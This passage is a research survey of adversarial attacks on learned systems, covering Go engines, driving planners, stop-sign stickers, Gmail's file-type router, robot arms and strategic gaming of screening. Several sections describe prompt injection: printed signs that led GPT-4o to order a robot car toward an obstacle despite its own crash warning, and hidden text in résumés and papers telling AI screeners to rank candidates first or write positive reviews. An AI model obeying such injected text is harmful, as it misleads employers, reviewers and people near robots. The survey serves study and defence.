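Many newer planners learn from recordings of human driving. They are harder to test fairly than a Go program because driving is mostly cooperative. Gleave and colleagues noted that even the best possible driver may be exploitable, since nobody can avoid every driver who tries to cause a crash. A collision is therefore evidence of a bad policy only if a better policy could have prevented it.

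*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tests planners on attacks that they can avoid by braking. In 82 scenarios, the car in front brakes sharply. Flow Planner, a learned planner, failed in 57% of them, compared with 14% of the original scenes from which the attacks were built. Diffusion Planner failed in 28%, compared with 9%. In almost all these failures, the planner was at fault for hitting the braking car. Across all types of attack, failure rates rose less, by 5 to 15 percentage points. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) also found more at-fault collisions when other cars cut in and braked, although it used only 25 selected scenarios.

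The effect was much smaller in a broader test. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) took a model that predicts how traffic normally moves and trained it to make one or two cars obstruct the planner's car, while limiting how unrealistic their movements could be. All seven planners they tested did worse, but the mean driving score fell only from 70.24 to 67.46. The planners mainly made less progress and came closer to collisions. The largest drop was 4.15 points, for Plan-R1, a learned planner that chooses its path from a map and the recent movements of nearby cars. A more aggressive search for attacks disrupted the planners more but made the traffic look less realistic.

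The two sets of results are compatible, because a planner can have a serious weakness in one manoeuvre and still lose little performance on average when traffic is only moderately hostile. Neither study found anything like the result in Go, where a single strategy won almost every game. All of these tests took place in simulation.

Some driving failures occur in prediction, the step between perception and decision. The PDM planner, a rule-based program, assumes that every other car will keep its current velocity. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) attributes the planner's higher collision rate to that assumption. The planner can have a car's exact position and speed and still be wrong about where the car will be two seconds later.

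### Whether misjudging a pattern is perception under another name

A sceptic can accept the Go result and still deny that it shows a weakness beyond perception. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it passes a grid of inputs through layers of local pattern detectors, as many image classifiers do. It receives the exact board position but still has to classify groups of stones as safe or unsafe. On this reading, it misclassifies a loop of stones as safe, much as a vision system misclassifies a sign with stickers on it.

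There is good evidence for this reading. Wang and colleagues took positions with a complete loop and broke it by changing one or two stones. They chose changes that left almost everything relevant to play the same, including which groups could survive and the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is much like changing an image in a way that should not affect its label. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that information passes around the loop inside the network, which has no way to detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network may then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as safe. Such miscounting sounds more like a failure of perception than of strategy.

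KataGo already receives liberty counts calculated by ordinary code, because Go programs had sometimes misjudged very large groups. The loop failure occurred anyway, which weakens the miscounting explanation but does not rule it out, since a network can give too little weight to a correct input. Wang and colleagues also compared activity inside the network for positions with and without a loop. They found clear differences in a few channels at layer 26 of about 40, but not in earlier layers. The network may therefore register the stones correctly and misjudge them later. But image classifiers also build up their categories over many layers, so a late error could still be an error of perception.

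Part of the disagreement is about what "perception" means. If it means turning raw data into a description of the world, it was finished before KataGo's network began to run. If it includes every judgement about the current situation, it also covers whether a group is safe. But that judgement is partly a forecast, because safety in Go depends on what both players can do next. A definition broad enough to include it would also make the PDM planner's bad prediction a perceptual error, and would leave few bad decisions as evidence against the sceptic.

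Experiments could still separate an error in the network's picture of the situation from an error in what it does with that picture.

| Test | If the picture is wrong | If the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the program which groups are in danger, and teach it to use that input | It saves the loop | It still neglects the loop |
| Measure whether the network's internal activity encodes the danger | The danger is missing or wrong | The danger is there, but the move ignores it |
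| Break the loop without changing the best play | The evaluation changes | The evaluation stays about the same |

Wang and colleagues ran the third test, and the result favours the sceptic's reading. The first test has a partial precedent in ladders, which are long forced chases across the board that Go programs often misjudged. KataGo's developers solved that problem by using ordinary code to work out the answer and supply it to the network. If the same fix worked for loops, the sceptic's reading would be much more convincing.

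The second test needs direct measurements, because a model's own account of its situation can mislead. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied two NVIDIA driving models that write out their reasoning as well as choosing a path. They left the camera images alone and randomly corrupted the spelling, capitals or word order of the text command. In simulation, the car strayed significantly further from its reference path than usual in up to 72% of runs. The models did not have perfect input, since the command was corrupted, but their written reasoning was only weakly related to the path they chose. Sometimes the path changed a lot while the reasoning hardly changed, so correct written reasoning would not prove that the model had acted on it.

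Some failures are hard to explain as errors of perception. Apollo's planner had the right coordinates and subtracted correctly, but its fixed margin produced the bad decision. No pattern recognition was involved. For a learned system, the best candidate is a Go position that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black can always win by connecting two of its groups whenever White threatens to separate them, which is a simple plan for people. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles to carry out the plan over many moves without a single slip, but they did not test that explanation.

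The robot runner fell because of what it observed, but nobody has shown whether its network misrepresented the blocker's position or represented it correctly and produced the wrong movements. A better sensor would not have helped in either case, since the runner already had the exact coordinates. Engineers could add the correct judgement of ladders to a Go program because they knew the program misjudged them. But nobody knew that loops could be used to beat KataGo consistently until an adversary had trained against it.

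## When a fooled component changes what the whole system does

A Go program's move goes straight onto the board, so nothing can correct a bad one. In a self-driving car, a wrong output from one program passes through several others before it affects the brakes, and any of them may correct the error or make it worse.

For years researchers rarely checked which of these happened. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks against self-driving software and defences against them. In 74.6% of cases, only the targeted component had been tested. For camera-based object detection, the most popular target, only 7.4% had tested a whole driving system. Two earlier surveys found whole-system testing in 100% of cases for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech and speaker recognition. Such testing is rarer for self-driving software partly because a real self-driving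 car could cost $250,000 and even a simulator takes a lot of work to adapt.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Most industrial driving software at the time of the survey split the work into stages. If somebody puts stickers on a stop sign, the resulting error can pass from one stage to the next.

1. The detector, a neural network, looks for objects in each camera frame. The stickers make it miss the sign in some frames.
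2. The tracker links detections from one frame to the next. It starts following an object after several detections in a row and drops it after several misses in a row.
3. The planner chooses a path and speed, using the tracked objects, the car's position and a forecast of how other road users will move. If the tracker still has the sign, the planner schedules a stop.
4. The controller turns the plan into steering and braking. The car moves, the camera sees the sign from closer up, and the cycle starts again.

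The error matters only if it lasts until the car is too close to stop. A car moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 15 metres. The detector can therefore miss the sign at 40 metres without consequence if it finds the sign at 20. Misses at 5 metres hardly matter either, because by then the car is already braking or can no longer stop in time.

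### Three attacks that worked on the detector

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) followed three published stop-sign attacks through all these stages. They printed full-size signs carrying the attacks, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign. In a driving simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates and let a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and standard controllers drive the car.

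When the detectors were tested alone, the attack success rate ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, depending on the attack and the detector. But the simulated car still stopped at the sign in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance. Under one attack, for example, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

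How many missed detections a tracker tolerates depends on its settings. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six missed frames in a row, while one research tracker waits for 40. If misses were independent, even a 98% miss rate would give only a 45% chance of missing the object in all of a given 40 frames. Misses caused by a sticker are correlated, so the real protection is weaker than this calculation suggests.

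The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the share of frames in which YOLO v2, an early detector, missed the altered sign, averaged over nine distance ranges. In five of those ranges, the detector could not find an ordinary stop sign either.

| Distance | Frames in which YOLO v2 found the ordinary sign | Frames in which it found the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
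| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The attack reduced detection only within 10 metres, which is about the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. A car at a steady speed takes twice as long to drive from 40 metres to 20 as from 20 to 10, so its camera sees a small sign for much longer than a large one. Earlier attacks had given every apparent size equal weight. The researchers instead weighted each size by how long the camera would see it, and left out the distances at which failing to detect the sign could no longer affect the stop. Together, the two changes raised the violation rate from zero to around 70% on average. Either change alone raised it by less than 30 percentage points.

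In tests of the detectors alone, the redesigned attacks were only about a third more successful overall, but their success rate more than doubled at the distances that mattered. The car's speed also made a large difference. Against YOLO v5, the newest detector tested, the redesigned attack made the car run the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph. At 25 mph, it never worked until the researchers adjusted it further, and then it worked in one of ten runs. A slower car can get closer to the sign before it has to brake, and the stickers are less effective up close.

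The detectors are now old. The first result showed that attacks designed without regard to braking distance had little effect on braking, which was never good evidence that driving software is safe. The result also depended on the settings, because when the researchers made the car brake more gently, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with one tracker and 50% with another. A patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions with a simulated pedestrian in about 47% of runs in its original form and about 82% after a redesign.

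### Four cars on a car park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers next tried the three attacks on four recent car models from popular brands, which they borrowed or rented. The cars recognise road signs and display them to the driver. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks, with stickers designed to fool publicly available detectors. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car at 5 mph past altered stop and speed limit signs, and counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

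The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, with three trials each. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models. One of the attacks had supposedly fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

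Three of the four cars also stored signs in memory and treated them as present after they were hidden. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where the sign had stood. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object for less than three seconds.

Memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the attacker has to prevent even a brief detection. But it cannot fully explain the low success rate, since the one car without a memory resisted every attack and the one car that was fooled had a memory. The cars' detectors may have differed too much from the public ones for most of the stickers to transfer. The test also measured a driver's display, so a successful attack meant that a warning was missing, not that a car drove itself through a stop sign.

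### Hiding a sign and faking one

The same memory that protects against hidden signs makes fake ones more dangerous. To hide a sign, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake a sign, succeeding at any one of those moments is enough. Let m be the number of moments and p the attacker's chance of success at each. If the moments are independent,

P(hiding works) = pᵐ

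P(faking works) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If a system checks for a sign at ten moments during each approach, and the attack's success at each moment is independent, hiding a sign requires the attack to work at all ten. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment therefore hides the sign in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. Faking a sign requires the attack to work at only one moment, so an attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches.

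Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that faking is never harder than hiding when the chance of success at each moment is the same, because faking needs to succeed only once and hiding must succeed at every moment. This holds even if the moments are not independent, but how much easier faking is depends on independence. If every moment succeeds or fails together, the two attacks are equally likely to work.

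A slower car has more chances to store the sign. If a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 22 chances at 5 mph but only about four at 30 mph. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign in 10% of slow approaches and 66% of fast ones. The slow test on the roof may therefore have made the cars look more resistant than they would be on a road. The low speed also makes the two successes more striking, because on these assumptions a sticker would have to block each chance about 99% of the time to succeed in all three runs half the time.

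The ranking of attacks changed when the researchers recalculated older results to allow for memory. One team had published both a hiding attack and a faking attack. When the attacker had full access to the detector, hiding was about three times as successful as faking by the usual measure, which averages over camera frames. With memory included, the success rate for hiding fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while the rate for faking rose to 87.6%. These figures come from public detectors and the formulas above, and nobody tested fake signs on the four cars.

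Engineers could make faking harder by requiring more detections before the car stores a sign, but this would make hiding easier. The figures below again assume ten independent moments, each with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign or a 10% chance of faking one.

| Detections needed to store a sign | Attacker hides a real sign | Attacker fakes a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
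| 3 | 93% | 7% |

Changing this number lowers one risk only by raising the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better detector or a second source of evidence, such as a map.

A similar difference appears in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which reports closed-loop simulations of cars that share sensor data with one another. False data made a car brake for no reason on 9 of 12 roads. False data that made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the car's lane delayed braking in only 4 of 10 cases, though in the worst of these the car had no time left to stop safely. The samples are small, and the two attacks differ in other ways. A separate program that checked the shared data detected the attack in all 22 runs.

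### One router in front of many scanners

In Gmail's malware scanner, later stages have much less chance to correct an early mistake. Nasr and colleagues explain that Google does not have the resources to run its most advanced scanners on every attachment. The system first looks for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a neural network that Google has published, is one of the programs that identify file types. It does not judge whether a file is dangerous, but if it mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

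When the researchers began, Gmail used the same version of Magika that anybody could download, so the researchers could run a white-box attack. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size. In a first test, which ignored whether the altered files would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. When files in seven common formats had to keep working, it took 13 bytes to reach 90%.

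These rates are for the component alone. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues got permission from the Gmail team and sent a malicious PDF to their own account. Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, and had to change it to get past several rule-based checks, so some computers might not open it normally. The delivery shows that fooling Magika can help to defeat the whole pipeline, but nobody measured what share of malware would get through this way.

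The researchers then looked for a defence that would still let Google publish a version of Magika. Retraining the private copy from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%. However, an attacker could reverse most of that drop by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

The defence Google deployed scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, because more rounds made the model much less accurate. An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but changes that fool those models are much less likely to fool Gmail's. Even with 512 substitutes, an attacker who changed 50 bytes fooled the protected model only 20% of the time.

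That is a large improvement, but an attacker who obtained the key and the model's parameters could still make a white-box attack. Malware writers also have no reason to stop at 50 bytes, and with enough changes, even random ones cause some errors. Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to stop being the easiest part of the pipeline to attack, which is a more modest goal than a model nobody can fool.

### When a later stage can correct an earlier one

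The harm from a wrong file type depends on how well the wrong scanner does. Let r be the share of malicious files that the attacker manages to misroute, s the share that the right scanner misses, and w the share that the wrong scanner misses. The whole pipeline then misses

(1 − r)s + rw.

Suppose the right scanner misses 1% of malicious files and the wrong one misses 95%. If the attacker misroutes 90% of the files, the pipeline misses 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 95%, or 85.6%. If a defence cuts misrouting to 20%, the pipeline misses 19.8%. Making the right scanner perfect would lower that only to 19%, because the misrouted files never reach it.

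A car's tracker is in a better position because it gets new evidence with every frame, and a few good detections can make up for many misses. A mistake can do harm or be corrected only in the short time before the car reaches the sign. An attacker who understands both facts can target that period, as the redesigned stop-sign attacks did.

An extra stage makes a system safer only if that stage can act in time on evidence the attacker has not already corrupted. Google reported that Magika let 11% more files reach specialised scanners, but it also gave attackers a new component to fool.

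### Driving models without separate stages

End-to-end driving models turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. In 2022, Shen and colleagues described them as still only for demonstration. They have no separate tracker to smooth out a bad detection, although they may learn to do something similar internally.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two of these models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. They disturbed only the camera images, not the other sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The first disturbance imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disrupting a camera's stabiliser, the second imitated coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and the third added ghost objects to the image. The attacker could not query the driving model or see its parameters. In the worst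 case the driving score fell by 99%, and even intermittent disturbances could cause severe failures.

The drive evidently failed even though the lidar data was accurate. But the driving score is hard to interpret because it combines very different failures. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but commits both offences once scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35. A car that stops permanently after 1% of the route with no offences scores 1. A fall of 99% could therefore mean a series of crashes or a car that barely moved. The main tests also used only one route, which was 1,130 metres long.

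Sahu and colleagues propose a separate program that compares overlapping camera views and successive frames to detect such attacks. This would restore some of the independent checking that an end-to-end design lacks. The program would not help when the images are accurate and the danger comes from other drivers, as in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), where the end-to-end model UniAD maneuvered to avoid a hostile car but still collided.

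In other tests, feedback between the car and its surroundings seems to have made matters worse. Teymoorianfard and colleagues used garbled text commands to make two NVIDIA driving models stray from their path. On single scenes, they tested many corrupted versions of a command and counted a success if any of them made the predicted path much worse. This worked in 33.6% of scenes with the older model and 11.5% with the newer one. In closed-loop simulation, they used just one random corruption at each step, and the car strayed in 72% of runs with the older model and 48% with the newer one.

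The two sets of figures use different definitions of success, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the errors grew. A closed-loop run counted as a successful attack if the car was well off course for a sustained period at any point, which gave the attack many chances to succeed. Even so, repeated observation did not protect these models as it had protected the car approaching a stop sign. Small deviations could build up, and each command came with a new corruption.

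A short conventional program that restored normal spelling and formatting cut the success rate of attacks on the older model's written reasoning from 84% to 43%. The researchers did not test the program against attackers who knew about it. Malicious commands in clean text had little effect on either model, so at least in these tests, damaged wording affected them more.

### Signs that give orders

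Some robots and experimental cars use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models can treat the text on a sign as an instruction, so an attacker can carry out prompt injection with a printed sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed an automated search for such signs. A language model suggested short phrases, and a second step adjusted the colours and other visual details so that the sign would work across many views of a scene.

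Most of their results are for the component alone. In tests on collections of images, the signs made GPT-4o give the attacker's chosen answer 72.8% of the time when picking a landing site for a drone, 81.8% when choosing a driving action, and 92.0% when identifying a police car. The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. With poorly chosen words, adjusting the colours achieved a success rate of only 6.3% in the landing task. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so an attacker could use a language that most passers-by do not read.

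In one simulated test of the whole task, a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a sign was placed on the other roof, it landed among the debris in 92% of runs, even though the height, angle and lighting kept changing. The system's separate stages offered little protection because the ordinary flight controller carried out whatever landing decision the language model made.

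Burbano and colleagues also used printed signs to attack a small robot car with an obstacle directly in front of it. GPT-4o gave the instruction to proceed for 4.3% of photographs without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These rates count instructions given in response to photographs from the car's position, not collisions. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better or worse.

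In one answer, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that the car could crash if it moved forward, but then told the car to go forward because of the sign. No separate part of the system acted on the warning. An emergency brake connected to a distance sensor could have stopped the car, because the sensor doesn't read signs.

Removing the cause is harder. A robot that ignored all written text, or obeyed only signs from authenticated sources, would not work well on a public street, where a car may need to follow a road worker's handheld sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate in its surroundings. Résumé screening has a similar problem, because the system also needs untrusted text to do its job.

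### Robot arms that fail at their tasks

Robot arms increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written command into movements. Several teams have attacked these models with printed patches. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without a patch and 12% with one. Its success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%. The attackers needed partial access to the model and a short record of the arm's movements, so these figures do not apply to an outsider who knows nothing about the system.

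An attacker without access to a model's internals may still be able to cause many failures. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports black-box attacks with success rates of 86.0% for digital patches in simulation and 79.3% for physical ones. The model also failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary patch, so part of the effect comes from having an unfamiliar object in view.

Extra cameras and smoothed movements can offset some of the error an attack causes in a robot. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object that only one camera could see lowered the success rate by only 14% to 19%. The drop was larger when the wrist camera saw the object than when the overhead camera did, probably because the wrist camera gives the arm more of the information it needs to handle objects. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) explains that patches are harder to transfer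 from simulation to a real robot partly because the real robot smooths its movements, which can compensate for some bad decisions. The patch still made the robot fail in every run, but only a few runs were tested.

The arm can also recover if the attack ends early enough. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real arm moved to a position the attacker chose and stayed there while the patch was in view, then continued its task when somebody removed the patch. An arm putting bread in a basket can pause like this without much harm, but a car on a motorway may not be able to. These robot tests mostly counted unfinished tasks, so their attack success rates do not show how often an arm would do something dangerous.

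## Whether people manipulate automated judgements about themselves and their work

Researchers staged almost all the attacks on cars and robots described so far. Automated judgements about people attract attacks from the people being judged, because the job applicant, borrower or author supplies the input and cares about the result. Many of them can change that input in a few minutes, without any technical skill.

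### Paying to pass

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the standard theory of how people manipulate automated judgements about themselves. The paper begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents who heard about it could buy books they never read. The paper calls this gaming, which it defines as using methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", bring an unintended advantage.

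They model it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant, whose true features are x, sees the rule and may present different features y at a cost c(x, y). If V(y) is the value of the verdict that y receives, Contestant chooses the y that maximises

V(y) − c(x, y).

Jury wants its verdict on y to be correct for x. Both players can win, unlike in Go, since a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student.

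Suppose a college wants everyone whose true score is at least 60 and sets its cut-off there. Each faked point takes an applicant the same effort, and acceptance is worth the effort of faking 10. An applicant with a true score of 52 fakes 8 points and passes. An applicant with 45 would have to fake 15 and doesn't bother. Everyone from 50 up can therefore pass, although somebody at exactly 50 only breaks even. If the college raises the cut-off to 70, only applicants from 60 up find it worth reaching, so the college accepts the right people again. But an applicant with a true score of 65, who already met the standard of 60, now has to fake 5 points to get in.

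In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost to qualified people the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution that becomes more accurate by accounting for gaming also raises this burden. If the college's qualified applicants are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a quarter of them fall below the new cut-off and face an average cost of 5, so the burden is 1.25. A cut-off of 65 would reduce it to about 0.3 but let in applicants from 55 to 60. Milli and colleagues think institutions should usually choose something between the two extremes. They note that creditworthy Americans already open extra lines of credit just to improve their credit scores.

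Faking can also cost some people more than others. If each faked point costs poorer applicants 2, they can afford only 5 points, and the cut-off of 70 shuts out those with true scores from 60 to 65. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models this by giving each group its own cost function. Milli and colleagues found that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution's decisions become more accurate.

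Raising the cut-off works only while faking is hard. At 0.1 per point, applicants would be willing to fake up to 100 points to be accepted, so anyone could reach any cut-off on a 100-point scale. The college could try to keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Otherwise it has to stop using the feature or make it harder to fake. Employers face nearly the same problem, because adding hidden text to a résumé takes almost no effort.

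### Hidden text in real résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software extracts from a file but a person can't see on the page, such as white letters on a white background. Of these résumés, 83,277 dated from July 2024 to November 2025, and the other 113,405 went back to July 2019.

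Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first uses ordinary rules to find text that is too small or too faint to read, then has a language model judge whether it looks like an attempt to manipulate. The second has a language model look for differences between an image of the page and the extracted text. Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and both flagged the same 517. The researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found deliberately hidden text in every one. When only one detector had flagged a résumé, it was right about half the time.

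Zhang and colleagues used the first detector for the full count, at a cost of about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound, but their checks do not quite support that. About 14% of the first detector's flags were wrong, which would lower the figure to 0.9%. They also examined 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But even if 1% of those résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time. The true rate could be somewhat lower than 1% or a good deal higher.

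More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no explicit instructions to a language model. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, along with some invented experience, qualifications and phrases copied from the job advertisement. Explicit instructions appeared in roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had used a computer search to find the most effective wording. The detector might have missed some cases, because wording found this way can look like gibberish left over from converting a file.

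General-purpose detectors of prompt injection look for instructions, so they are poorly suited to catching applicants, who tend to hide keywords instead. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two found no more than seven of the 100, and the third flagged nearly all 10,000 résumés.

The practice is also older than screening by language models. In the longer dataset, the first detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from 2019 to 2023, when hidden keywords could already fool simpler matching software. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either. In the newer dataset, the rate also fell, from about 1.5%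 to 1.0%, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés kept growing because more people were applying.

None of this shows whether hidden text gets anyone a job. Zhang and colleagues counted attempts in résumés that came without hiring decisions, and they chose not to test the attacks on live systems, where testing might have harmed real applicants.

### What a line of self-praise does to a ranking

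Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how adding a sentence to a résumé affects a model's ranking of candidates. They gave two language models an advertisement for an IT support job and ten résumés from invented candidates to rank. Some résumés included an added sentence that either praised the candidate in general terms or instructed the model to rank the candidate first. Neither sentence mentioned any new qualification. In one version of the test, all ten candidates had five years' experience, and in the other, five of them had ten years.

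The table gives the average number of places that a candidate gained when nobody else added anything.

| Candidate and added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All equal, praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| All equal, instruction | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| More experienced, instruction | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Less experienced, instruction | 6.5 | 2.6 |

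The average starting place among ten equal candidates is 5.5, so a candidate can gain at most 4.5 places on average. This means that with DeepSeek-V3.2, one sentence without substance moved a candidate almost to the top. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed the instruction.

Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, but their figures imply that this was normal for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the instruction. The average place of the five less experienced candidates can't be worse than 8, so a gain of 6.5 places must have put the candidate with the instruction at 1.5 or better on average.

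The benefit shrank as more candidates used the same trick. Among equal candidates ranked by DeepSeek-V3.2, it had nearly vanished once about 80% of them did so. Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening becomes more resilient when manipulation is widespread. But the gain would shrink even if the model remained completely gullible, because there are only ten places. If the candidates who cheat take all the top places, simple arithmetic gives these averages:

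| Candidates who cheat | Places gained by each | Places lost by each honest candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

As more candidates cheat, each cheat gains less, but honest candidates lose more by staying honest. They therefore have a growing reason to cheat too, much as the college's higher cut-off made the applicant with 65 pay.

The experiment covered one job, two models and one measure of quality, so the effects may differ in size in other settings. It also tested only the two kinds of sentence, whereas real applicants mostly hide keywords. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on 150 pairs of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles, and counted an attack as successful if the model moved the candidate into a higher match category. With four small open models, hidden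 keywords succeeded 9% to 23% of the time, while hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 49% to 81% of the time. Applicants seem to favour one of the weaker methods, at least against language models, though keywords may work better on the older matching software that many employers still use.

How an employer sets up a model can matter more than which model it is. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time when it did minimal reasoning and about 21% when it did a lot, averaged over all the methods. Mu and colleagues also tried adding a rule that the model should reject anyone who tries to cheat. Attack success fell by 10.1 percentage points, but here too the defence harmed honest applicants, as false rejections rose by 12.5%.

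All these rates are for a model's ranking or rating, which is only one part of hiring. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses synthetic résumés and counts an attack only if it changes the screening outcome. A recruiter will probably still read the résumé before anyone gets an offer.

### Papers that address the reviewer's chatbot

Academics can try the same thing when they suspect a reviewer will paste their paper into a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in papers on the preprint site arXiv. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the site for typical wording and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a wholly positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with impressive strengths to praise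 and trivial weaknesses to mention.

Anyone can check such cases, because arXiv publishes papers' source files. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) shows the commands that make the text white and tiny in one case. But conferences receive only the finished PDF. Authors could include an instruction in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper on arXiv, so Lin regards 18 as a minimum.

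A search for known phrases also misses instructions that are worded differently. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that picks out text resembling an instruction and checks whether it is visible in an image of the page. The tool found hidden instructions in preprints, theses and numerous CVs, and nearly all of those in CVs were for the model to recommend the candidate. Zhang and colleagues found mostly keywords because they looked for any hidden text.

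The idea of hiding text in papers to influence AI reviewers seems to have spread from people who were warning about it. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a blog post, traces it to a tweet by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a research paper the following month, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Ye, Pang and colleagues added small white text to papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and had a language model review them. The hidden text listed points for the review to make, and over 90% of them appeared in it. The share of the model's points that human reviewers had also raised fell from 53% before the manipulation to 16% after it.

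The average rating rose from 5.34 to 7.99 out of 10, from borderline to clear acceptance. Ye and colleagues trained a separate model on real reviews to estimate these ratings from the reviewing model's text, so the numbers measure how favourable the reviews sounded. In their simulation of a whole conference, replacing 5% of the human reviews with manipulated ones pushed 12% of the papers in the top 30% out of that group.

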